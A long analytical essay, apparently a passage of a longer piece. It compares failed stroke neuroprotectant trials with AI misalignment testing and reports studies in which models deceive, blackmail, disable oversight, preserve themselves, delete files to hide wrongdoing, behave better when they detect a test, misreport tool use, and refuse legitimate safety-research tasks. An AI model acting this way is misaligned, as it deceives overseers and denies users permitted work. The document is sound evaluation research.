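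The researchers calculated the 74% overall figure for untreated rodents after a temporary blockage and the 2% figure for patients differently, which makes the two harder to compare directly. For rodents, they calculated how much each study's average infarct volume grew between the two scans. For patients, they calculated each person's growth and took the median. Suppose three patients have infarcts of 10, 20 and 60 millilitres, and only the largest grows, to 120. The median growth is 0%, but the average volume rises from 30 to 50 millilitres, or by 67%.

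Something like this may have happened in Bern. Schmidt-Pogoda and colleagues also fitted a line to the patients' data. The line predicts growth of about 0.26% an hour for each hour the artery had been shut. After a five-hour blockage, that would be 1.3% an hour, or 31% over a day. A median of 2% fits this prediction only if a minority of patients had a lot of growth.

Other studies of patients have found more growth. *Ischemia/reperfusion injury in acute human and experimental stroke* cites three recent scanning studies in which infarcts expanded around or after thrombectomy. In one, Sah and colleagues scanned 33 patients about five and 24 hours after the procedure, and found that infarcts grew even in those whose arteries had reopened best. This study is a closer match to the rodent studies than the one in Bern, because both scans came after the procedure.

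Two larger groups of patients had substantial growth too, but they included people whose arteries had not reopened:

- *Association of anemia and hemoglobin decrease during acute stroke treatment* reports average infarcts of 27 cubic centimetres before thrombectomy and 41 afterwards, an increase of about half. It had both scans for 180 patients, and the artery had reopened in 75% of them.
- Tate, Polding and colleagues (2021), in *Predictors of Early and Late Infarct Growth in DEFUSE 3*, found a median growth of 30.3 millilitres in the first day among 70 patients from a thrombectomy trial.

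Schmidt-Pogoda and colleagues acknowledge some conflicting results but play them down. They call growth of 34% and 36% in the two arms of another trial negligible, although it is more than the 23% they found in rodents given neuroprotectants. They attribute the greater growth in two older studies to early thrombectomy devices, and note that only 14% of patients in one study using newer devices had substantial growth.

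If that 14% is typical, "no target" holds for all but about one patient in seven. A drug that helped only those patients would have an average effect across all patients 14% as large as its effect in them. The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to the inverse square of the effect, so a trial that enrolled everyone would need about 50 times as many (1 ÷ 0.14²) as one that selected those patients in advance. A drug might also help without limiting infarct growth, by preventing the brain swelling or bleeding that harmed two of the three patients Conti and colleagues described.

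The argument does less to explain the older failures, because most patients in those trials did not have their arteries reopened (Xiong, Liu and Yang, 2018, *Refocusing Neuroprotection in Cerebral Reperfusion Era*). But the table suggests a different problem. Neuroprotectants cut growth by 69% in rodents whose arteries reopened (from 74% to 23%) and by only 38% in those with permanent blockages (from 68% to 42%), perhaps because less of the drug reaches the tissue when the artery is shut. If so, laboratories that mostly used temporary blockages would have expected too much from trials in which most arteries stayed closed.

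### Magnesium in the ambulance

A drug could also work before the artery reopens, if patients got it early enough. Matossian, Starkman and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the amount of greater brain ischemia protection time*, calculated that patients in ESCAPE-NA1, the first large nerinetide trial, had the drug for only 22 minutes before blood flow returned. They put the loss in a typical stroke at 5.4 millilitres of brain per hour, so even a perfect drug would have saved only about 2 millilitres in that time. If paramedics had given the drug, patients would have had it for 94 minutes before blood flow returned, and a perfect drug would have saved about 8 millilitres.

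The FAST-MAG trial tested early treatment directly (Saver, Starkman and colleagues, 2015, *Prehospital Use of Magnesium Sulfate as Neuroprotection in Acute Stroke*). Paramedics in 315 Californian ambulances gave magnesium or placebo to 1,700 people with suspected stroke. Treatment began a median of 45 minutes after the patient was last known to be well, and 74% of patients got the infusion within an hour. That is slightly sooner than SPAN's rodents got fasudil.

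Magnesium made no difference. After 90 days, 52.4% of patients given magnesium could live independently, compared with 52.8% of those given placebo, and the average disability score was 2.7 in both groups. Treatment was no more effective in the first hour than in the second.

FAST-MAG's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that lateness alone caused the earlier failures, but magnesium was a weak candidate. *Magnesium*, a review written before FAST-MAG's results came out, describes six small trials in stroke patients, none of which showed a clear benefit. IMAGES was also neutral, though patients treated early seemed to do better. FAST-MAG was partly a retest of that subgroup finding and, like most such retests, did not confirm it.

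Magnesium also enters the brain slowly. Saver and colleagues note that its level in the fluid around the brain peaks about four hours after an injection if the blood–brain barrier is intact, and sooner if the barrier is damaged. According to Braeuninger and Kleinschnitz, a stroke takes several hours to damage the barrier, so a drug given very early meets a mostly intact one. FAST-MAG may therefore have given the injection sooner without getting magnesium to the penumbra any sooner. However, magnesium protected rats even though it presumably enters their brains slowly too, so slow entry alone may not explain the trial's result.

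The trial also couldn't rule out a small benefit, since the confidence interval extends to 19% higher odds of independence across all patients. Paramedics treated patients before a brain scan, so the trial included some with a brain haemorrhage (23%) and some who had not had a stroke (4%). If magnesium helped only those with ischaemic strokes, their odds could have been roughly 27% higher.

FAST-MAG also did not reproduce the conditions in which neuroprotectants work best in rodents. Only about a third of its patients with ischaemic stroke received a clot-dissolving drug, and few had a thrombectomy. They got the neuroprotectant early, but mostly while the artery was still blocked, whereas ESCAPE-NA1 patients got it later, shortly before the artery reopened. Few trial patients have had both early treatment and a reopened artery. Those who had both in the nerinetide trials seemed to benefit,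 but that was the subgroup result found only after the trials had failed.

### How disease can shorten the window

Timing and illness are hard to separate because disease can speed up the death of the penumbra. Letourneur, Roussel and colleagues scanned rats from 30 minutes to four hours after a permanent blockage and found a larger damaged area in hypertensive rats than in normal ones. Some of the hypertensive rats were bred to have high blood pressure, while others had developed it from a problem with the kidney's blood supply, so the inbred strain's other genes are less likely to explain the result.

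The rest of the evidence is mixed. *Chronic hypertension and perfusion deficits conjointly affect disease outcome after tPA treatment* found larger lesions in hypertensive rats a day after a clot-induced stroke, despite treatment with a clot-dissolving drug. But *Comparison of infarct volume and behavioral deficit* found similar infarcts in hypertensive and normal rats after a one-hour blockage. Yao and Nabika cite evidence that hypertensive rats have a smaller penumbra, the tissue that can still be saved, yet they also list "a similar therapeutic time window" among the advantages of using them. Both could be true, because a smaller penumbra doesn't necessarily die sooner. They also describe an experiment where three months of blood-pressure treatment before the stroke shrank infarcts by about 40%, so patients with well-controlled blood pressure may lose less tissue than untreated rats do.

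If disease shortens the window, early treatment would hide the effect. Suppose the penumbra halves every four hours in healthy animals and every two hours in hypertensive ones, and a drug saves a fixed share of what is left.

| Delay before treatment | Penumbra left, healthy | Penumbra left, hypertensive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 97% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 71% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 25% |

A laboratory that treated healthy and hypertensive animals at ten minutes would find almost no difference between them and conclude that hypertension hardly matters. At four hours, the drug would save half as much tissue in the hypertensive animals as in the healthy ones. Pooled estimates suggest that treatments lose a fifth to a third of their effect in aged or ill animals, but early treatment is common in the underlying studies, so the loss could be larger in patients treated hours later.

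Adding old and ill animals without changing the delay before treatment would only partly correct the mismatch. To measure the effects of both illness and delay, a laboratory could treat healthy and hypertensive rats at four delays, with a separate control group for each combination. That makes 16 groups, or 256 surviving rats at 16 per group, and even then the experiment could detect only large differences.

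### Timing against age and disease

Late treatment is a more convincing general cause of failure than old age. Alteplase has been shown to work less well in patients when it is given later, while their age does not seem to reduce its effect. In nearly every older trial, patients were also treated later than the animals had been, whichever process in the brain the drug acted on. Hypertension is harder to dismiss than age, partly because it may do some of its harm by shortening the time available for treatment.

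But timing doesn't explain everything either. NXY-059 had worked in animals treated about as late as the average SAINT patient. FAST-MAG and FRONTIER (the nerinetide trial run in ambulances) treated patients early and were still neutral. Veliparib didn't help SPAN's young mice even when they got it within an hour of the stroke, so neither late treatment nor old age is needed to explain its failure. If the recent Chinese trials hold up, some drugs may even work when patients start them a day or more after the stroke, presumably by acting on slower processes than the early death of neurons.

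*How to Pick a Neuroprotective Drug in Stroke Without Losing Your Mind?* argues that late treatment alone could have made a trial fail, so most past failures do not show that the drugs were useless. This argument is fair, but it doesn't show that the drugs would have worked if given sooner. For most of them, the only evidence that they would have comes from the animal experiments, whose reliability is in doubt.

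Some of the data needed to separate the effects of timing from those of disease already exist. In the FAST-MAG trial, Saver and colleagues found no sign that magnesium's effect differed between patients under 70 and older ones, but hypertension was not among their planned subgroups. Other researchers can request the trial records and check whether the effect differed in patients without hypertension. About 380 patients had no history of it, enough to detect a large benefit in people treated within an hour or so, but not a modest one.

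## Misalignment tests: experiments that vary how realistic the setting is

Stroke researchers can change one feature of an experiment, such as the animal's age or the delay before treatment, and see whether the drug still works. Researchers can test an AI model for misalignment in a similar way, by keeping the model fixed and changing how realistic the test is. The results so far suggest that an unrealistic test can make a model seem to behave better or worse than it would in deployment. Also, after some remedies, a model passes simple tests but still misbehaves when the prompts are slightly different.

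### What a simplified test looks like

Many misalignment tests place a model in a short invented scenario that includes a temptation to misbehave. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes several. In one, a model managed an imaginary stock portfolio. Its manager emailed to press for better results, and another employee gave it an insider tip. Sometimes the model traded on the tip and then misled the manager about it. In another, researchers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it that nothing else mattered. They then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism to reach their goal.

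These tests involve no real money or people, and the tools the model uses are often simulated too. When it sends an email or runs a command, another program may make up the reply. In Petri, a widely used auditing tool, one AI model plays the user and the tools while researchers watch how another behaves. Some experiments also use a "model organism", which here means an AI model deliberately given one flaw.

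| | Simplified test | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | A short invented scenario | Ordinary work, sometimes lasting hours or days |
| Conflict or temptation | Planted, often with the acceptable ways out removed | Usually absent, and accidental when it arises |
| Instructions | Sometimes extreme, such as to reach a goal at all costs | Mostly mundane and often vague |
| Tools | Few, or simulated | Real files, accounts and websites |
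| People | None, or a user played by another AI model | Real users, who may notice mistakes |
| Surrounding software | Minimal, or the same for every model | Different in each product |
| The model | Sometimes a small one with a single deliberate flaw | Usually a large one trained on many tasks |
| Signs that it is a test | Often obvious | Usually absent |

### What corresponds to a stroke drug

The closest match to a stroke drug is a remedy for misalignment, such as an extra round of training. The model organism corresponds to the young, healthy rat, and the deployed system to the patient. A remedy might reduce misbehaviour in a simple model organism but fail in a deployed system. As with drugs, this could happen because the first result was wrong or because the remedy has a smaller effect in the deployed system.

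A misbehaviour rate measured in an invented scenario is a looser match for the stroke experiments, because it corresponds to the size of the stroke in untreated animals rather than to a drug's effect. The rate can be badly wrong even when the test measures a remedy's effect correctly. Suppose a remedy cuts misbehaviour from 40% to 20% in a test and from 1% to 0.5% in real use. The test's rates are 40 times too high, but it correctly shows that the remedy halves misbehaviour. Someone choosing between remedies mostly needs to know that effect, though the rate is needed to decide whether a system is safe to release.

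Model organisms also resemble strokes caused by the filament method. In both cases, researchers produce the problem quickly and in a way they can control, and a remedy may work only against problems produced that way.

Misalignment tests differ from animal stroke experiments in two ways. First, researchers can put the same model into a simple test and into real use, whereas stroke researchers have to move from rats to patients. If the model they test is the one that the developer is going to release, only the setting differs. Second, an AI model may behave better when a scenario looks like a test, but noticing the experiment wouldn't shrink a rat's infarct. The animal experiments therefore have no counterpart to evaluation awareness, which means that a model recognises or says that it is being tested.

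### The same model with its evaluation awareness suppressed

The easiest way to study evaluation awareness is to sort a model's runs by what it wrote during them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this in its June 2025 study of agentic misalignment. In one scenario, a model learned from an email that an employee was having an affair and could then blackmail him. The researchers compared how often blackmail occurred in runs where the model had written that the scenario was real and in runs where it had written that the scenario was a test.

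This comparison has the same weakness as an observational study of patients, because nobody assigned the runs to the two groups at random. More careful reasoning might make a model more likely both to notice odd details and to refuse to blackmail. The "test" runs would then show less blackmail even if noticing the test did not itself change the model's behavior.

The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Anthropic's report on its tests of that model, describes a later experiment that avoids this problem by directly changing the model's awareness of being tested. As a language model reads, it produces long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to concepts. To find patterns for being tested, the researchers gave the model pairs of similar sentences, one about an AI undergoing testing and one about an AI in an ordinary conversation, then subtracted one set of numbers from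 the other. They obtained four patterns this way. They took ten more, including one they labelled "fake or suspicious content", from a tool that picks out recurring patterns.

The researchers then suppressed one pattern at a time while the model worked through a scenario. The model's training and the text of the scenario stayed the same.

| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 said it was a test | Misaligned actions, normal | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Misaligned actions, older Sonnet 4 |
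|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 scenarios) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the pattern | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 scenarios) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The honeypots were invented scenarios that gave the model an opportunity and a motive to do something wrong. In one, the model played a company's assistant that had been passing the company's techniques to students. A compliance scan was about to expose this, but during a maintenance window the model could delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused. When the researchers suppressed one of the testing patterns, it did its routine work and then deleted the files.

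In that scenario the model had refused without saying that it was being tested, so awareness may affect a model's behaviour without appearing in what it writes. Researchers therefore can't solve the problem just by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test. Doing so would also remove every run of the sabotage test and over 80% of the honeypot runs, leaving fewer than 20. Even 0 misaligned actions in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14% (since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

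Suppressing a pattern might also cause misbehaviour by damaging the model's reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 deleted the files without discussing whether it should, which is unusual for this kind of misbehaviour. To check for damage, the researchers suppressed ten random patterns by the same amount and found no misaligned actions. If they ran each pattern on all 100 honeypots, that is 0 in 1,000 runs. This makes general damage an unlikely explanation, though the patterns for testing and fiction could still overlap with patterns for ethical caution.

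The table also helps to show how much of Sonnet 4.5's apparent improvement over Sonnet 4 depended on recognising tests. In the worst case, suppressing that awareness undid 8 or 9 of the 11 percentage points gained on the honeypots, or about three-quarters, but only a few of the more than 40 points gained on the sabotage test. Anthropic fairly concludes that awareness explains part of the improvement, but that part varies so much between tests that no single correction would work for all of them. The honeypots closely resembled scenarios from the model's training, which may be one reason it recognised them so often. The comparison may also understate Sonnet 4.5's improvement, because Sonnet 4's rates come from normal runs and might also have risen if its awareness had been suppressed.

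In longer simulated conversations, suppression mostly made Sonnet 4.5 more willing to follow harmful instructions. The researchers did not see it start pursuing aims of its own. In one conversation, the model ran a mining operation that was poisoning villagers' water. Normally it called the scenario a test and refused, but with the "fake or suspicious content" pattern suppressed, it kept maximising production.

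Anthropic's card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, reports a similar experiment. According to the passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression led to "modest increases" in some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever had set the model up, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more open to misuse in deployment than the tests suggested. Or the model may spot suspicious requests partly by considering whether they are tests, which it would also do when the requests came from real users.

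If the second reading is right, suppression removes a safeguard that the deployed model would still have, and so exaggerates the danger. thezvi says it should not be hard to find out which reading is right. One way would be to check whether the model's awareness patterns also become active on harmful requests from real users.

Evaluation awareness is also hard to measure. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on a more recent model, reports that Opus 4.8 more often mentioned being tested than its recent predecessors did, but that results from Petri suggested the opposite.

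### Do invented scenarios prove anything?

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) argue that contrived scenarios reveal little about how often a model would misbehave in real use. Researchers often make the bad action the obvious way to reach the goal. In the blackmail study, the researchers say their scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. An actor's convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show that he is likely to commit crimes, and a model's behavior in an invented role may be just as poor a guide to what it does elsewhere.

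They compare this research with experiments in the 1970s in which chimpanzees seemed to have learned sign language. One researcher later studied the recordings and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

Many of the AI studies also lack a control condition. Suppose a model is told both to answer as many questions as possible and to shut itself down, and it sometimes keeps answering. To check whether it is resisting shutdown, researchers could give the same model contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it wavered just as often about dessert, the first result would show only that the model handles contradictory instructions inconsistently.

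Much of this is hard to dispute. AISI itself warned in its contribution to the Sonnet 4.5 system card that the rates it found do not indicate how often the behaviour would occur in normal deployment. It also said it was making its tests more realistic, in line with Summerfield and colleagues' suggestions.

A contrived scenario can still show that a model's training has not ruled out a kind of behaviour, which matters if the model is widely used. Suppose people give a model 100 million tasks, one in a million contains a conflict like the one in the test, and the model misbehaves in 10% of such conflicts. It would then misbehave ten times. A test can help to estimate the 10%, provided its scenario is close enough to the real conflicts, but researchers can only learn how often such conflicts occur from real use.

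Contrived tests are also defended as a way to rank models, even if the rates themselves mean little, but a ranking is fair only if the test seems equally artificial to every model. AISI found that Sonnet 4.5 acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4 and less than a third as often as Claude Opus 4.1. However, Sonnet 4.5 also said unprompted that it was being evaluated in 16.6% of runs, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1, so some of its better behaviour may come from recognising the test. Apollo Research, a non-profit that ran its own tests of Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out the same explanation for the model's low rate of deception.

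The critics' examples mostly concern tests that exaggerate misbehaviour, but artificial tests can also hide it. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), an AISI study that used simulated computer systems, distinguishes two kinds of awareness. A model that treats a website as simulated may do things to it that it would not do to a real one, so the test overstates the danger. If the model recognises that its alignment is being tested, it may behave unusually well, and the test then understates the danger. Most of the models, in a majority of their runs, considered whether the internet services they reached were simulated. Both errors can affect the same test, and the misbehaviour rate alone doesn't show which is larger.

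Making tests more realistic may only partly stop models from recognizing them. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates test awareness caused by the environment, such as implausible replies from a tool, from awareness caused by the task itself. If an opportunity for blackmail is enough for a model to recognize the test, better simulated websites would not help.

It is also unclear who should judge realism. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), researchers asked people to rate their invented scenarios and got an average of 4.10 out of 5 for realism. This doesn't show that a model would find them realistic too, since it may notice signs that people miss. Human judgement can at least catch the worst cases. Anthropic reports that the tests Sonnet 4.5 called out were generally ones that would also look very odd to a human reader, and that its evaluation awareness scores were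 about 25% higher when researchers did not filter out implausible scenarios. (Some newer tests start from records of real use instead.)

### The software around the model

A deployed model comes with instructions, tools, memory and an interface, which together are often called a scaffold. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as a function of three things:

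B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model, S the scaffold and C the context, including the users, the kind of work and the human oversight. A test that holds S and C fixed can't show how the system would behave if they changed. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes on the model's first answer, while the other makes it prompt for the patient's allergies and other medicines before it recommends anything. The two systems could differ greatly in safety, and testing the model alone would not reveal the difference.

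Vishwarupe and colleagues tested whether a scaffold has the same effect on every model by trying four scaffolds on three models, which produced 180 transcripts. They scored each response from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user to check it. A scaffold with explicit instructions to give such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, averaged 0.33 with every scaffold. Llama 4 Scout scored highest as a plain chatbot.

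This is effect modification, like a drug that works in one strain of rat and not in another, so developers can't assume that a software change that helps one model will help the next. But the scores measure how much help users got in checking answers, not misbehaviour, and there were only about 15 transcripts for each combination of model and scaffold. The main scaffold also told the models to do what the researchers were scoring, so the result may mostly reflect how well each model follows instructions.

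### Do remedies carry over?

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that most resembles testing a drug in two kinds of animal. They made model organisms in a well-known way, by training models on examples of giving users insecure computer code without warning them. Models trained this way also begin to give hateful or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers tried several remedies and tested each one with both ordinary questions, such as how to make money quickly, and prompts that resembled the training examples.

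| Remedy | Model | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, prompts resembling the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilute the insecure code to 20% of the training examples | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| The same | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Train afterwards on 10,000 harmless chat examples | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Have the user ask for the insecure code for teaching purposes | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

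The first remedy failed badly outside the standard test. In the second round of questions, the researchers only told the model to put its answer into a Python code template, yet more than a fifth of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned. A developer who had tested the model with chat questions alone would have thought the remedy had worked. People often ask deployed models for text in code format, so this trigger is realistic.

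The second remedy did much better. Dubiński and colleagues stress that misaligned answers were about ten times as common with the code template as without it, but they were still very rare even with the template. The ratio is large mainly because the rate on ordinary questions was almost zero. The third remedy's weakness also depended on the model, since only 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers to the teaching prompts were misaligned.

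A remedy can make bad behaviour more common in some settings. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, in the hope that the model won't repeat it when the instruction is absent. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on examples that teach GPT-4.1 to call itself Hitler when a question has a particular format. Without inoculation, the model did so in 31% of answers. After inoculation, seven of ten trained models did so in at most 1% of answers. But when the test included the inoculation instruction, the rate was nearly 100%, and for some models it was high even with an instruction with the opposite meaning. A different inoculation instruction worked better, and the behaviour returned only with prompts very similar to that instruction.

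The remaining problem may be smaller in the training that developers actually use, where a model often learns from its own answers. In a simpler experiment, the exact inoculation instruction led GPT-4.1 to give misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when it had learned from another model's answers, but 11.6% when it had learned from its own. In the second case, similar and opposite instructions no longer produced any misaligned answers.

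Evidence also comes from more realistic training. In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. They found that safety training on chat prompts improved its behaviour in chat-like tests, but the model still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where it acts through tools.

Dubiński and colleagues call their experiments small-scale and artificial. They also knew which bad examples they had used, so they knew which prompts to try. A developer who doesn't know that bad examples have slipped into the training data would have to guess which prompts to try.

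#### Fixes found by AI researchers

Developers have also begun to use AI systems to search for remedies, which makes it more important to know whether success in a test carries over. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train ten failures out of small models, including deception and flattering the user. They measured each fix by how much of the gap between the untreated score and a perfect score it closed. If a model scored 0.5 before and 0.8 after, for example, the fix closed 60% of the gap:

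(0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 60%

The best fixes closed between 26% of the gap (for flattery) and 96% (for cheating on a task's scoring). These figures are probably too high, because the agents usually tried 150 or more methods for each failure and some would have scored well by luck. The results from three settings that the agents had not optimised for are more useful. The best fixes beat the untreated model on a test that the agents never saw, on almost all the simulated Petri conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Fixes developed against a single test did not carry over well, which supports the STAIR-like idea of testing a remedy in varied conditions.

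None of these settings involved real users or real consequences. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are "only proxies for deployment misalignment", and they did not check whether the fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks.

They also tested a model closer to a deployed system by having another AI agent fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours the agent closed 65% of the safety gap, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The model was realistic, but the setting was not, because the agent improved the model's score on simulated Petri conversations. The 65% was measured on the same kind of conversation, so this is weaker evidence of carry-over than the results for the small models. The researchers rejected any fix that made the model more aware of being evaluated, which guards against one way the score could improve without the behaviour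 improving.

A direct test of whether such a fix carries over would need four groups, as in the experiments with young and old animals: the same model with and without the fix, in a simple setting and in a realistic one. If misbehaviour were rarer in the realistic setting, that half of the test would need many more runs. For a fix that halved misbehaviour from 10% to 5% in the simple setting, the formula used earlier to compare success rates gives about 440 runs in each group. For one that halved it from 1% to 0.5% in the realistic setting, each group would need about 4,800. Running the model that many times would be far easier than testing as many old rats, but someone would have to check each run for misbehaviour.

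## Misalignment tests set beside behaviour in real use

Researchers have to compare a test with real use to learn how far they can trust it, however realistic it looks. Outsiders can seldom do this because, as OpenAI acknowledges, users' conversations are private and laboratories usually cannot share them. AISI used its own staff's work instead, and OpenAI used conversations from ChatGPT.

### The AI Security Institute's own coding sessions

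The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. The researchers told each model it was an assistant inside an AI company, gave it a research task, such as making another model less inclined to preserve itself, and left it ways to do the task badly on purpose. They also wanted to know whether the models could tell from the task or the environment that they were being tested.

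They separated the two causes in four steps:

1. They collected records of their colleagues' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. These were real tasks in a real environment.
2. A language model summarised each session as a task. The researchers then had models do those tasks in a simulated environment built on the auditing tool Petri.
3. They ran the sabotage scenarios in the same simulated environment, so that now the task was invented too.
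4. They showed models these records and asked which came from tests. Sometimes a model compared two records, and sometimes it judged one on its own.

If models can tell the second set from the first, they are recognising the test from its environment, but if they can tell only the third set from the first, they are recognising it from the task.

The models could barely tell the first two sets apart. When they compared two records, most did worse than guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. They recognised the sabotage scenarios much more often, and explained that these involved unusually sensitive, high-stakes work. So the researchers had mostly removed the clues in the environment, but the models could still recognise a test from its task.

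The researchers don't state how many sessions or records they used, which makes the 62% hard to interpret. The margin of error would be about 13 percentage points with 50 comparisons, so the result could be chance, but only about 4 points with 500, which would indicate some real ability. The real sessions also all came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones came from whichever model was judging, so Opus 4.5 may partly have been detecting that two different models had written them. Although the summary says that all the models failed to tell the difference, the researchers did not include GPT-5, the only OpenAI model, in these comparisons.

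The researchers found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few runs, but the researchers read some of these and judged them all false alarms. This is only mildly reassuring because, as they acknowledge, a model might sabotage research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it, and some of the models did suspect a test. Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered without reasoning first and 36.3% when it reasoned. For Opus 4.5 the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%.

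The researchers argue that suspicion caused by the task may undermine a test less than suspicion caused by the environment. If a company really asked a model to do such sensitive work, the model would probably suspect a test then too, so its behaviour in the test would still be a fair guide. That is reasonable for now, but it will stop being true if this work becomes routine for models and no longer makes them suspicious.

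One behaviour, refusing to help with safety research, appeared both in the tests and in real work. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 often refused in the test scenarios. Outside the tests, Sonnet 4.5 refused to format some text describing those scenarios. It also refused to help edit transcripts so that models would report being in deployment during a test, until a researcher wrote out why the work mattered. Opus 4.5 refused the second request even with the explanation. Two anecdotes can't show how often this happens in real use, but they show that the refusals were not just a product of the simulation.

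### Forecasts from ChatGPT conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) went further in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by checking forecasts against what happened after release. Three of the OpenAI researchers had described an earlier version of the idea in December 2025.

The researchers start with a random conversation between a user and a model already in service, and cut it off after one of the user's messages. The new, unreleased model writes the next reply. Another model grades that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, they grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way. For hateful content, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was 25.1 bad replies per 100,000, and the rate in real use was 39.0.

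The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers compared their forecasts with an older kind of test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The older test covers only nine kinds of forbidden content, so there are 27 comparisons across three changes of model. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common.

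| Change in the real rate | Forecast from ordinary conversations | Older test with difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Smaller | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |

The older test did little better than chance at predicting the direction of large changes, getting 7 of 13 right, while the newer method got 12. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, the failure rate for violent wrongdoing on the older test rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. Three of the older test's six misses were for extremist content, where no model had failed any prompt and the test therefore predicted no change. Its failure to detect any of that behaviour is a weakness, but the gap between the methods is smaller without those three cases, with the newer method getting 9 of 10 right and the older test 7 of 10.

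The forecasts for GPT-5.4 also did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay where it had been for GPT-5.2. They came closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and their average score was no better (p = 0.66). They did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold. Those are the categories a developer most needs to know about, but the developer learns which they are only after release.

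#### When the researchers made the forecasts

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts come close to real predictions, because the researchers worked out the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts afterwards. They registered the first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

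The first set did not clearly beat the older test (p = 0.13), but the second did (p = 0.006). The researchers then found errors in the figures they were comparing against, and correcting them weakened the result to p = 0.047. They say this last figure should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The April forecasts are still good evidence about the method, because nobody had looked at the answers beforehand, but they are weaker evidence that OpenAI could have used it in time to affect the release decision.

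#### Where the forecasts went wrong

The researchers' worst forecast was for what they call calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of simulated replies would have found it before that model's release. So the method could reveal a new kind of misbehaviour and still greatly underestimate how common it was in a later model.

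To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write its replies again in its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any gap between simulated and real rates had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors came from this source. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Using conversations with an older model contributed less to the errors than failing to reproduce the software around the new one.

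Recognition was much less of a problem with the simulated conversations. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 98.9–100% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of those from real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones. Spotting a test when asked is different from suspecting one unprompted, but the model's unprompted remarks followed the same pattern. GPT-5.2 reasoned explicitly that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2–26.8% of traditional alignment tests.

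#### What ordinary conversations leave out

A sample of ordinary conversations is a poor way to find rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing even one case:

1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.10

For GPT-5.4, the researchers could expect to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 1 in 35,000 replies. A slightly rarer kind could still occur more than 2,000 times in 100 million replies.

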